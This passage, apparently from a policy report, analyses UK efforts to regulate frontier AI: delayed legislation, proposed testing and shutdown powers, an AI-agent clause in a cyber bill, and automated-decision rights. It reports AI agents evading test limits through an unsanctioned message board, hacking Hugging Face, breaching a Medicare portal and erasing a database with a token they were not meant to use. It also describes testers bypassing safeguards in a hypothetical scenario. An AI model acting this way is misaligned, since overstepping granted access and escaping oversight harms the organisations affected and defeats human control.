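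In late 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign by Control AI, a group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They included Jonathan Berry (Viscount Camrose), who had been AI minister under Rishi Sunak and had argued against Holmes's first bill. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported that he wanted the law to deal explicitly with systems that could threaten human existence. Andrea Miotti, Control AI's chief executive, called the government's approach "timid" and said mandatory standards might be necessary within two years. Officials replied that existing regulators already covered AI and that they had to avoid hindering innovation.

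The pressure grew after Burnham took over. PoliticsHome's *We must legislate to ensure the AI revolution delivers for us all* (2026), an article for *The House* magazine, quoted "For Us", the slogan on which Burnham had won his seat, and asked how technology was working for us. Byrne's committee recommended statutory powers in November. None of this forced a vote on a frontier AI law, but members got ministers to put their reasons on record, which ministers had mostly avoided in 2025.

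### Why there is still no bill

American pressure is the most popular explanation for the postponements, and it fits early 2025 and late 2026 fairly well, but not the beginning. Joe Biden was president when the government left the bill out of its first King's Speech, and Kyle made his firmest promise after Trump had won the election. Reynolds's fear of losing access is partly about Washington, but the companies themselves could also decide that Britain was too much trouble.

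By the government's own account, the copyright dispute explains the bill's delay in the year from June 2025. It is a poor explanation for why ministers dropped both AI and copyright in May 2026, because they could have separated the two subjects again and brought back the short bill.

The growth agenda probably made ministers reluctant to be seen regulating AI at all, but a frontier law would hardly have affected the businesses they were worried about. The manifesto commitment covered only a handful of companies, not start-ups that build on other companies' models. Even in his growth plan, Clifford had urged ministers to act quickly on frontier rules.

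Ministerial turnover contributed to the delay. Kyle held the job for 14 months and Kendall for ten, and Burnham then divided their department among three others. Each new minister needed time to learn a technical subject and had little reason to push for a predecessor's promise. But Kyle, who served longest and had the clearest plan, produced neither a bill nor a consultation. Vallance also stayed in post through both of their terms and now chairs the AI Taskforce, so the government retained some knowledge of the earlier work.

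Drafting was difficult too, for the reasons that Mythos 5.1 illustrates, and it got harder as companies moved from chatbots to agents that act on their own. A definition written in 2024 might have needed changing before the bill became law. Still, the EU managed to write duties for these developers, and British ministers could have left the thresholds to secondary legislation. The government also never published a rough proposal and asked for corrections, which is the usual way to deal with a hard drafting problem.

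Perhaps the simplest reason for the delay is that ministers lost little by waiting. AISI already had access to most of the important models without a law, so a bill would have meant a fight with the companies for little extra access. Ministers' reasoning should have changed in September 2026, when Anthropic and the White House showed how easily that access could stop. Ministers instead negotiated to restore it, and once they succeeded, a law was no longer urgent.

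## Proposals for statutory powers over frontier models

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still thought a law was urgent after Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access. *Guardrails for growth*, which the committee published five weeks later, on 18 November 2026, listed ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety. The committee objected mainly that when AISI and a developer disagree about a risk, the developer decides. It wanted the government to make that decision and answer to Parliament for it.

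The committee did not think any single law would be enough. It described five approaches that might be needed together: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. Targeted rules specify exactly what a company must do, but they cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. A general duty also covers unforeseen dangers, but it leaves some uncertainty about what companies must do. British employers have had such a duty since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Inspectors and courts took decades to work out what it means in practice, and AI developers and their regulator would have much less time.

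Any of these laws would need to say which harms it aims to prevent and how much risk is acceptable, which is the first gap on the committee's list. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The law would also have to say which models it covers. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its most demanding category if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, discusses other criteria, including a model's training data, its number of users and any particularly dangerous capabilities. A computing threshold is easy to check but goes out of date quickly, while a capability threshold can't be applied until someone has tested the model.

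### What each power would do

British law already contains something similar to most of the powers the committee found missing. The table combines the committee's gaps with the nearest existing law, so the sanctions are plausible designs and not quotations from the committee:

| Power | Who would use it, and against whom | Likely sanction | Hold on a company abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | A regulator, with AISI running the tests, against frontier developers | Fine based on worldwide revenue, or a ban on sales | Good if the company wants British customers |
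| Safety evidence | The regulator, against the same developers | Fine; prosecution for false statements | Good, as a condition of selling here |
| Incident reporting | The regulator, against developers and perhaps outside testers | Fine for late or missing reports | Fair, though the regulator may never learn of an unreported incident |
| Rules on internal use | The regulator, against companies running unreleased models | Fine; an order to stop | Weak, unless the work happens in Britain |
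| Stopping a release | The regulator, with a right of appeal for the developer | Fine; court orders to block access | Good for paid services, almost none for published weights |
| Liability | Injured people, against developers or their importers | Compensation | Depends on finding assets or an importer in Britain |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, against an employer that punishes them | Compensation from an employment tribunal | Covers mainly people who work in Britain |

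The Online Safety Act 2023 is the obvious model for reaching foreign companies. It applies to services with many British users wherever their owners are, and Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Fines do not always work on companies with little to lose in Britain, such as the American message board 4chan. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in 2025 for ignoring requests for information, and its lawyers said it would not pay. OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose because they have London offices and large British customers.

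A law giving AISI access to models would be of little use unless it guaranteed a version with the safeguards off and a minimum time to test it. It would also need to set AISI a deadline, because a slow test could otherwise keep a product off the market for months.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, has proposed barring companies from selling untested models. The advantage over a fine is that a company would lose money every day until it arranged a test, so it would have no reason to stall. The UK could also enforce the ban against companies abroad without having to collect money from them. However, the ban would not cover models released only in the US, such as Mythos 5.1, and it would cover open-weight models only if it applied to free downloads.

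Ministers could impose a much milder sanction without any new law by publicly naming the developers that refuse tests. The same committee asked for this in 2024, according to Wired-Gov.

The committee treats the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of independent checks on companies' claims as separate gaps. They need different remedies, because a company can submit extensive evidence that no outsider can verify. A regulator could read commercially sensitive material in confidence, such as the passages missing from METR's report on Anthropic, much as medicines regulators read manufacturers' trade secrets.

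Burnham suggested on 30 November that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). At most companies the experts would work in California, so Britain would probably have to accept experts whom the US government also approved.

**Incident reporting.** In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Onwurah to Narayan, asked which reporting requirements applied to such an incident and whether they were adequate. Data protection law requires companies to report serious breaches of personal data within 72 hours, but an agent can escape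 from a test without accessing any personal data.

Requiring companies to report incidents is probably the cheapest of these powers for both the government and the companies. But companies will report less if every report leads to a fine. Aviation law addresses this by requiring airlines to report serious occurrences while limiting how those reports can be used against the staff who make them. A good reporting law for AI would also cover testers, since the most serious incident known in Britain that July happened during AISI's own tests.

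Developers can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, including to help build the next one. AISI warned in its letter to Burnham, which he read out to MPs, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". This danger comes from work inside the companies, so a test just before release would catch it late or not at all.

British law would be weakest before a model is released. A regulator could inspect Google DeepMind in London, but not a data centre in Texas. If Parliament gave it the power, it could also order a dangerous experiment in London to stop, much as health and safety inspectors can stop dangerous work in a factory. Britain could require any company that sells models in the country to report on its unreleased ones too, but the US government would be much more likely to object to that than to a test of a finished model.

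A regulator with power over model releases could order a developer to delay a model in Britain, offer it only to vetted users, or withdraw it. Courts could order cloud providers and app stores to cooperate. Developers would need a fast way to appeal, because a mistaken order could seriously harm their business when competitors launch new models every few weeks.

The committee lists safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so any effective check has to come before then. The committee points out that Chinese developers increasingly publish such models, and a British regulator has almost no power over a Chinese company that gives its model away and has no British office.

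**Liability.** Compensation claims need no new regulator. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a person injured by a defective product can sue its producer or importer without proving negligence. The Act may not cover software used over the internet, and it doesn't cover most financial losses. Parliament could extend it to AI models and stop developers from using contracts to pass the risk to their customers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights said that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm. But liability works poorly for the worst risks, because no company could pay for a pandemic, and victims of a cyber attack may never find out which model the attackers used.

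**Whistleblowers.** People who have left AI companies, or are thinking about leaving, are among the strongest sources of information about them. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs in October that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). British employment law already protects workers who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety. Since few legal duties apply to frontier developers, an employee who reports a skipped test has to argue that skipping it endangered someone. A legal duty to test would make that argument unnecessary. It would help an engineer in San Francisco less, because she normally can't bring a claim in a British employment tribunal. A confidential British channel for reports would still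 be useful to her, but she would depend on American law for protection if her employer found out.

### Whether AISI should enforce the rules

The committee says that AISI is not a regulator, and it wants to protect the cooperation and talent AISI relies on. That points towards a separate body for enforcement, even though AISI has the staff and experience to use most of these powers and making it the regulator looks like the simplest solution.

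The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI independent of ministers but keeping it technical and non-regulatory. AISI would improve tests, promote international standards and support outside assessors. Companies now tell AISI how their safeguards work so that it can attack those safeguards more effectively, and their lawyers would be much more wary of this if the same officials could fine them.

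A separate regulator only partly solves the problem. Companies will soon treat the two as one organisation if AISI passes on everything it learns, but if it passes on nothing, the regulator will have to repeat the tests with a second team, which Britain has trouble paying for. Parliament would need to define what AISI must hand over, such as a finding of severe risk that the developer has not fixed, and leave the rest confidential. In air safety, accident investigators similarly work separately from the regulator and keep witnesses' statements largely confidential.

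The damage to cooperation is also easy to exaggerate, because the voluntary system broke down in September without pressure from any British regulator. A bank may dislike its supervisors and still answer their questions. But Britain could lose informal help that no statute can compel, such as an engineer's hint about where a safeguard is weak.

There is less agreement on how broad the regulator should be. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants a regulator for the models themselves, mainly to enforce companies' existing promises on testing and transparency. He argues that regulating a model's design would leave less for other regulators to do. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants a single AI regulator for the whole supply chain. It would have to cover recruitment tools and facial recognition as well as frontier models, and urgent cases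 could easily crowd out severe but unlikely ones.

### A worked example: an American release

Suppose a company in San Francisco has been using a new general-purpose model internally for two months and plans to launch it in three weeks.

Companies currently decide whether to let AISI test their models, and they may check with Washington first. The White House has withdrawn its September request to keep new models from AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). It could make another. At best, AISI gets perhaps ten days with a model.

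On the eighth day, AISI's testers get past the safeguards and obtain usable instructions for making a dangerous virus. They tell the company, which adds a filter that blocks most versions of the attack. AISI thinks this is inadequate and asks for a month's delay. The company disagrees and launches on time. AISI can warn ministers, and a minister can telephone the chief executive, but neither can do anything else about the launch, and Parliament may never hear of the dispute.

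If Parliament had closed the gaps the committee identified, the regulator would have known about the model from the time the company began using it internally. Before launch, the company would have had to submit its safety evidence and give AISI the access set out in law. When AISI found the weakness, it would have told the regulator. After hearing the company's side, the regulator could have ordered the company to keep the model off the British market until it had fixed the problem.

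The company could then spend the month on a better safeguard, which would help its customers everywhere. It could launch in the United States on time and in Britain later, which would make British users safer from misuse by each other but not from an attacker in another country. It could also appeal. If it launched in Britain anyway, it would face fines and a court order, and its business customers would probably stop using the model before either took effect.

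If the White House instead told the company in this example not to show AISI the model at all, Britain would still get the model today, but without a test. A strict ban on untested models would leave Britain without the model as well, through no fault of the company. The law would therefore need an exception letting the regulator accept American test results or allow a limited release to hospitals and cyber defenders. Ministers would have to be willing to use the exception without giving in every time, which would be harder than writing it into an Act.

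### Would Britain lose access to models?

This is Jonathan Reynolds's main objection to compulsory testing, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). The cost could be large, since the business committee cites OECD estimates that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. The committee drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because it thinks businesses and the public will not make full use of AI they do not trust.

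The best evidence on whether rules keep models out of a country comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and records whether each reached Britain and the EU at the same time as the United States. For those that did not, it gives the most likely reason, judged from public sources. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

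Those percentages come to about 68 cases across the two markets. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. So Reynolds is right that regulation can delay models. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, said policymakers should take this into account when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

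But the regulation in question was mostly data protection law, particularly its limits on training models with personal data, and it affected models that handle images, audio or video more than those that handle text. A company can't easily retrain a model to satisfy a privacy regulator, but it can much more easily allow a test of the finished model, especially if it already lets AISI run one. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused delays, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study and could not be enforced until August 2026.

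The British figure is also a poor measure of how much anyone lost. It counts minor and major models equally and doesn't separate short delays from models that never arrived. Meta accounts for a disproportionate share, with about 15% of its releases delayed or withheld in Britain. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The EU had to wait once, for 71 days, and only for the web version of Claude 3 Opus.

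The case on the other side has weaknesses too. The researchers could not see inside the companies, which may find it convenient to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready. Past delays also don't show how a company would respond to a kind of law that Britain has never had. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that companies may leave if Britain requires things they don't already do elsewhere, and that this argument gets stronger if the Trump administration treats foreign rules for American models as overreach.

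Its answer is to base a British law on the companies' existing international commitments and on the EU's requirements. Such a law would add little to their costs, and few companies would give up British customers to avoid work they had already done for European ones. This seems right to me for evidence and incident reports, but less certain for a power to stop a release, because the British regulator could decide differently from the European one.

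GovAI found no case of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model from Britain or the EU in the first five months of 2026. Over the same period, companies began to release some of their most powerful models only to selected organisations. Citing these releases and the June order against Anthropic, GovAI's researchers concluded that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier to access than regulation. This suggests that ministers may be worrying about the wrong government's policies. Britain has no frontier AI law that it could offer to repeal in return for better treatment.

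### What one country's law can achieve

Reynolds also argued that no single country could deal with the problem by law. The committee accepts that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

He is clearly right about some risks. If a criminal abroad uses an American model to attack a British hospital, it makes no difference whether the model was legal in Britain. A British law would still strengthen AISI's position when it asks for access. A fix that a company makes for the British regulator will usually reach all its customers, because maintaining a less safe version for everyone else is more work. Ritchie adds that regulating models would give Britain more influence in international negotiations.

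The government's own conduct also weakens the claim that a national law is pointless, because in October it sought some of the powers such a law could grant by proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticised the clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

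### Where companies, experts and the public stand

The companies are less hostile to rules than Reynolds's warning implies. Burnham told MPs that he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that even they were becoming worried about the lack of guardrails. This is his account of private conversations, and developers who want guardrails may not want a British regulator. Better evidence comes from Europe, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, which commits them to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign. OpenAI therefore seems willing to accept such duties in a large market, but it is unclear whether it would accept a British power to stop a launch.

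Security officials have moved closer to the committee's position. Most clearly, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for outside access to models before release. In October, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, had warned about rogue actors' interest in using AI for cyber attacks and biological weapons. Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. These warnings and reports make it harder for ministers to treat the risks as remote, although they do not show that a testing law would have prevented the attacks.

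The public wants more regulation, at least in general terms. In a survey of about 3,500 people that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In the Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, Lord Holmes quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The survey did not cover whether people would accept later access to new models in return for more regulation, which is the choice Reynolds says they face.

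### An international code through the G20

Burnham's alternative is to get other countries to agree first. The United States is due to hand Britain the G20 presidency at the Miami summit, and Britain will then have 2027 to turn his four principles into the "Manchester Compact". The G20 has a great advantage over a British law because both the United States and China are members. If both accepted common tests, companies could not avoid them by choosing one market over the other, and Britain would no longer risk being the only country to have annoyed the US government.

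The G20 is a poor place to make binding rules, however. Its declarations have no legal force, and because it works by consensus, the American or Chinese government could remove anything it disliked. The most likely result is a more detailed version of the promise that companies and governments made at Bletchley Park, again without penalties. Burnham's principle of independent verification would be the hardest to agree on, because it might require China and the United States to let outsiders examine models that both regard as strategic assets.

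The business committee wants an international convention in addition to domestic law, and has called for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. Even a binding treaty would need an Act of Parliament before a British regulator could enforce it against a company. Britain would also find it easier to persuade other countries to accept outside testing if it already required such testing at home. Ministers could reply that an early British law might put off the American government before talks began.

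Ministers could publish a draft bill during the G20 presidency, use it as a starting point for the talks and change it to match whatever the G20 agrees. If they wait for the talks to finish before drafting it, a bill is unlikely to reach Parliament before 2028.

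## The AI agent clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

While the frontier AI bill was delayed, ministers added a much narrower AI power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and covers services such as hospitals, power and water. The House of Lords agreed to the government's clause on 26 October 2026. It would let ministers make rules for incidents in which an organisation may have lost oversight or control of an AI agent, but it leaves nearly all the detail to later regulations.

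### The law on essential services

The bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which the UK made to carry out an EU directive and kept after Brexit. The regulations cover operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, usually above a certain size, such as water companies that supply at least 200,000 people. They also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services, except small ones. These organisations must take proportionate steps to secure the computer systems they depend on and report serious incidents to a regulator. Each essential sector has its own regulator, and the ICO oversees the digital services.

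UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which ministers introduced on 12 November 2025, would extend this regime considerably:

| | 2018 regulations | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Essential services, online marketplaces, search engines, cloud services | Also larger data centres, medium and large managed service providers, companies controlling at least 300 megawatts of smart appliances, and designated critical suppliers |
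| What they report | Incidents with a significant effect on the service | Also incidents likely to have one |
| Deadline | 72 hours | First notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 |
| Highest ordinary fine | £17 million | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

Managed service providers are companies that run or support other organisations' IT. In the Lords debate of July 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the government said the bill covers them because their deep access to customers' systems makes them attractive to attackers. The same argument applies to AI agents, which often need passwords and permissions to do their work, but the original bill had no clause about them.

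In committee on 5 February 2026, the Conservative shadow minister Ben Spencer proposed changing the factors that decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. His amendment, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), would have added whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way that was new to the sector, even if someone had prevented the harm. Ministers took up a similar idea eight months later.

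### The incidents of 2026

In late April, a coding agent made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. After a problem with its login details, the agent found a token for the company's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the storage holding the live database. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, uses the case to argue that calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it got the power to cause harm. At PocketOS, that power came partly from a token in a file the agent could read.

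A more serious case for governments came in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face and the unsanctioned actions in AISI's own cyber tests followed in July.

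As the Medicare delay illustrates, companies decide how, when and what to report after such incidents, a problem described in *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). A government that learns of a breach three months late may find the useful records gone.

Most of these incidents would probably have fallen outside the British regime if they had happened in the UK. PocketOS does not provide an essential service, and neither does AISI. The 2018 regulations cover NHS trusts but not central government departments, so they would apply to a health data portal only if a body they cover ran it. Hugging Face might count as a cloud service. The clause is therefore an odd response to these incidents, but a reasonable response to the fear that something similar could happen at a power company.

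### The October package

Narayan set out the government's wider response on 12 October. His written statement did not name the incidents, but he said agents were increasingly able to act on their own and the risk of serious incidents was growing. Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* that Narayan also wanted more done about unauthorised activity by agents.

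The most developed part of the package used AI for defence. Government experts had used frontier models in two pilots to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. This should make government systems harder for people or agents to attack, but it does less to protect against an agent that a department has itself installed and given a password.

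Plans for responding to agent incidents were at a much earlier stage. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AISI and the digital department were still working out what government should do when an agent causes serious harm. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and further than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that the response would need new expertise. Narayan also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no legal power to stop them. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough.

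The government planned to follow with advice for businesses in a National Cyber Action Plan. It first meant to publish the plan by the end of 2025, then postponed it in July 2026 when Keir Starmer resigned. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government missed another target in mid-November and that officials were then aiming for 9 December. A Lords committee had just written that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including foreign cyber attacks.

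### What the clause allows

In the October statement Narayan had said only that he was considering how to strengthen the bill. The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it a week after that.

An incident triggers the new powers if it may be due to a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The word "may" matters because investigators often can't tell at first whether an agent exceeded its instructions, followed badly written ones or was hijacked by an attacker. The power would be almost useless if a regulator had to prove loss of control before investigating.

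The clause leaves the key definitions to later regulations. Ministers will have to decide how much independence makes a program an "agent", since ordinary automation has run pumps and power grids for decades. They will also have to decide whether an organisation has lost oversight whenever nobody is watching an agent, or only when nobody could have understood or stopped it. Broad definitions would lead to many reports of trivial errors, while narrow ones would miss new kinds of failure.

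Those regulations could give authorities powers to inspect organisations, require tests and impose penalties. Narayan's statement describes four things that ministers want the strengthened regime to achieve:

- organisations identify and report near misses, as well as incidents that cause damage
- they reduce the risks that AI creates across the organisation
- someone establishes properly what happened in an AI incident
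- others learn the lessons, so that the same failure does not recur elsewhere

An AI agent that misuses a password at one water company may do the same at another that bought the same product, and the second company can prevent this only if it hears about the first case. Ministers will need to decide how much protection from fines to give companies that report promptly.

Before ministers can use the powers, they must consult, and Parliament must vote on the regulations. This is a safeguard against a hasty rule, but Parliament can only accept or reject the regulations, not amend them. The government also introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments in the Lords, after MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill, so Elle Smith's complaint in UnHerd about thin scrutiny is fair.

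### Where the bill stands

The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), which still described the bill as proposed legislation four days later. The bill does not appear to have received Royal Assent by early December.

Ministers do not seem to have opened a consultation on the agent regulations either. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that they promised secondary legislation and a consultation with industry when they tabled the amendment. The compliance website compliancehub.wiki had expected a consultation in 2026 on implementing the whole bill, which it thought would take practical effect in about 2028. The agent rules could come sooner, but nobody has yet settled the definitions they need.

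### A worked example: an agent at a water company

Suppose a water company with 1.5 million customers uses an AI agent to decide when to run its pumps, so that it buys electricity when prices are low. A British software firm sells the agent, which runs on an American developer's model over the internet. The company has told the agent to recommend changes at one pumping station and to leave the controls to staff.

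One night the agent finds an engineer's login in a maintenance file and switches off the pumps at four stations. An operator notices after 40 minutes and restarts the pumps by hand, and nobody loses water.

Under the 2018 regulations the water company probably has no duty to report, because the supply continued. Under the bill it would have to send a first notice within 24 hours if the incident was likely to have a significant impact. The company could argue that the operator had already removed that risk. A near-miss rule made under the agent clause would settle whether it had to report. The report would go to the water regulator, with a copy to the NCSC. Neither the software firm nor the developer would normally have to report separately to the regulator, unless the software firm counted as a managed service provider or a regulator had designated one of them as critical.

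The evidence of what an AI agent did may be split among three companies. The water company has the logs of its control system, the software firm may have the agent's instructions and a record of each step it took, and the developer may hold the model's outputs for only a few weeks. A regulator can demand documents but can't recover deleted ones, so a useful rule would require all three companies to preserve their records as soon as anyone suspected a loss of control. The regulator might also want to rerun the agent under the same conditions, which would be difficult if the developer had since changed or withdrawn the model. Ministers still have to decide which of these duties to impose, and on whom.

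The water company is responsible for what the agent did, at least to the regulator. It left a login where the agent could read it and relied on a written instruction instead of a technical barrier, so it could be fined for poor security. Under international guidance described in Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, a human likewise remains accountable for what an agent does. The guidance also advises organisations to start with small, low-risk tasks, and pumping water to 1.5 million people does not fit that description.

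The company might recover some of its costs from the software firm, depending on their contract. Recovering anything from the developer would be harder, because the company has no contract with it. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) identifies important gaps in liability for agents, especially for the developers of the models. The British clause would not fill them, because a regulator's fine does not compensate anyone.

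### Does it reach foreign developers?

Smith argued that the bill could regulate AI developers through its rules on critical suppliers. If an energy company or data centre used a model, or built something on an open-weight one, the rules could cover both the model and its developer. In its factsheet on the clause, the government says it does not intend to create a general regime for AI.

Smith is partly right. As introduced, the bill lets a regulator designate a company that supplies a regulated organisation directly and relies on computer systems to do so. A failure of those systems must also be capable of disrupting the service, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in at least part of the country. The government's examples, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, are companies that supply diagnostics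 to the NHS or chemicals to water companies. An American developer that sold a model directly to a large energy company could meet this test if the energy company could not run safely without the model.

The claim is much weaker for open-weight models. Their developers often have no dealings with the people who download them, and the models run on users' own computers, so a failure of the developer's systems would not interrupt them. Designation would also be difficult in the water example, because the American developer supplies the software firm, not the water company. Regulators also have to designate suppliers individually, so a developer would not automatically come under the regime because one power station used its model.

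UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) lists probing amendments from August on whether a "relevant digital service" covers AI agents and language models. If it does, developers could have ordinary security and reporting duties without being designated as critical suppliers.

The factsheet is good evidence of what this government intends, but it does not bind a later one. Regulations will decide the clause's reach, within the limits of the Act. Even on a broad reading, an incident triggers the clause, so it would not give AISI the right to test a new model before release, which was the purpose of the bill Labour had promised.

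### Powers to switch systems off

Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were also exploring a stronger measure, the power to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. At the time, peers were calling for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch", to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

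Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, had already drafted a version for the Commons. According to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, it would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during a security or operational emergency. The government's agent clause covers investigating incidents and enforcing rules, and does not go this far. Separately, the bill lets ministers give directions to regulated organisations when national security is at risk, and they might be able to use this power to make a water company disconnect an agent.

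A shutdown order would work best against a system in a British data centre. It could not switch off a model running in Texas, although ministers might be able to block British access to it. Closing a whole data centre would also cut off its other customers, possibly including hospitals. If essential services come to depend on a few foreign models, turning one off could cause the kind of disruption the bill is meant to prevent. Ministers could give such an order much more easily if the operator could still run its pumps by hand, like the one in the example.

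## Automated decisions about people in business and government

Ministers have yet to define when an organisation has lost oversight of an AI agent. A similar question has arisen under data protection law since 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people rights over important decisions that software makes about them without human involvement. Britain kept those rights after Brexit and rewrote them in 2025. They apply to banks, employers and government departments, and no other British law gives people such a general right to challenge an automated decision.

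### The right inherited from the EU

Article 22 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (UK GDPR, 2020) gave people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation could still make such a decision if it was necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person could ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. The *Data Protection Act 2018* set separate safeguards for decisions authorised by law.

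Article 22 was stricter about sensitive information, such as data on health, ethnicity, religion or union membership. An organisation could use such information in an automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

Article 22 applied only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In its guidance on the old rules, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the ICO said that human involvement had to be active and "not just a token gesture". But an organisation could still claim to be outside Article 22 by having an employee approve each result, and the people affected could rarely find out how carefully the employee had checked it.

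### What the 2025 Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, after a long dispute over copyright amendments. Section 80 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's reliability. The definition is close to how the ICO already interpreted the old law, so by itself it did not change the law much.

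The main change is in Article 22B, which puts special conditions on automated decisions mainly when they use sensitive data. With ordinary data, an organisation no longer has to fit one of the three old exceptions to automate a significant decision. It can rely on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own "legitimate interests" if it weighs them against the interests of the people affected. It can't rely on the new ground for pre-approved purposes such as preventing crime. The ICO described the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

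Article 22C contains those safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions taken about them, and must let them comment on the decision, contest it and get a human to intervene.

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which effects are significant. Parliament must approve the regulations, and ministers cannot use them to amend the safeguards in Article 22C. But ministers could still exempt many decisions from those safeguards by defining a quick glance at a screen as meaningful involvement.

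In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated on 31 March 2026, the ICO says the reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer has to do this in every case, before the decision takes effect. A quick glance, spot checks or having designed the system do not count.

### A loan refusal before and after the reform

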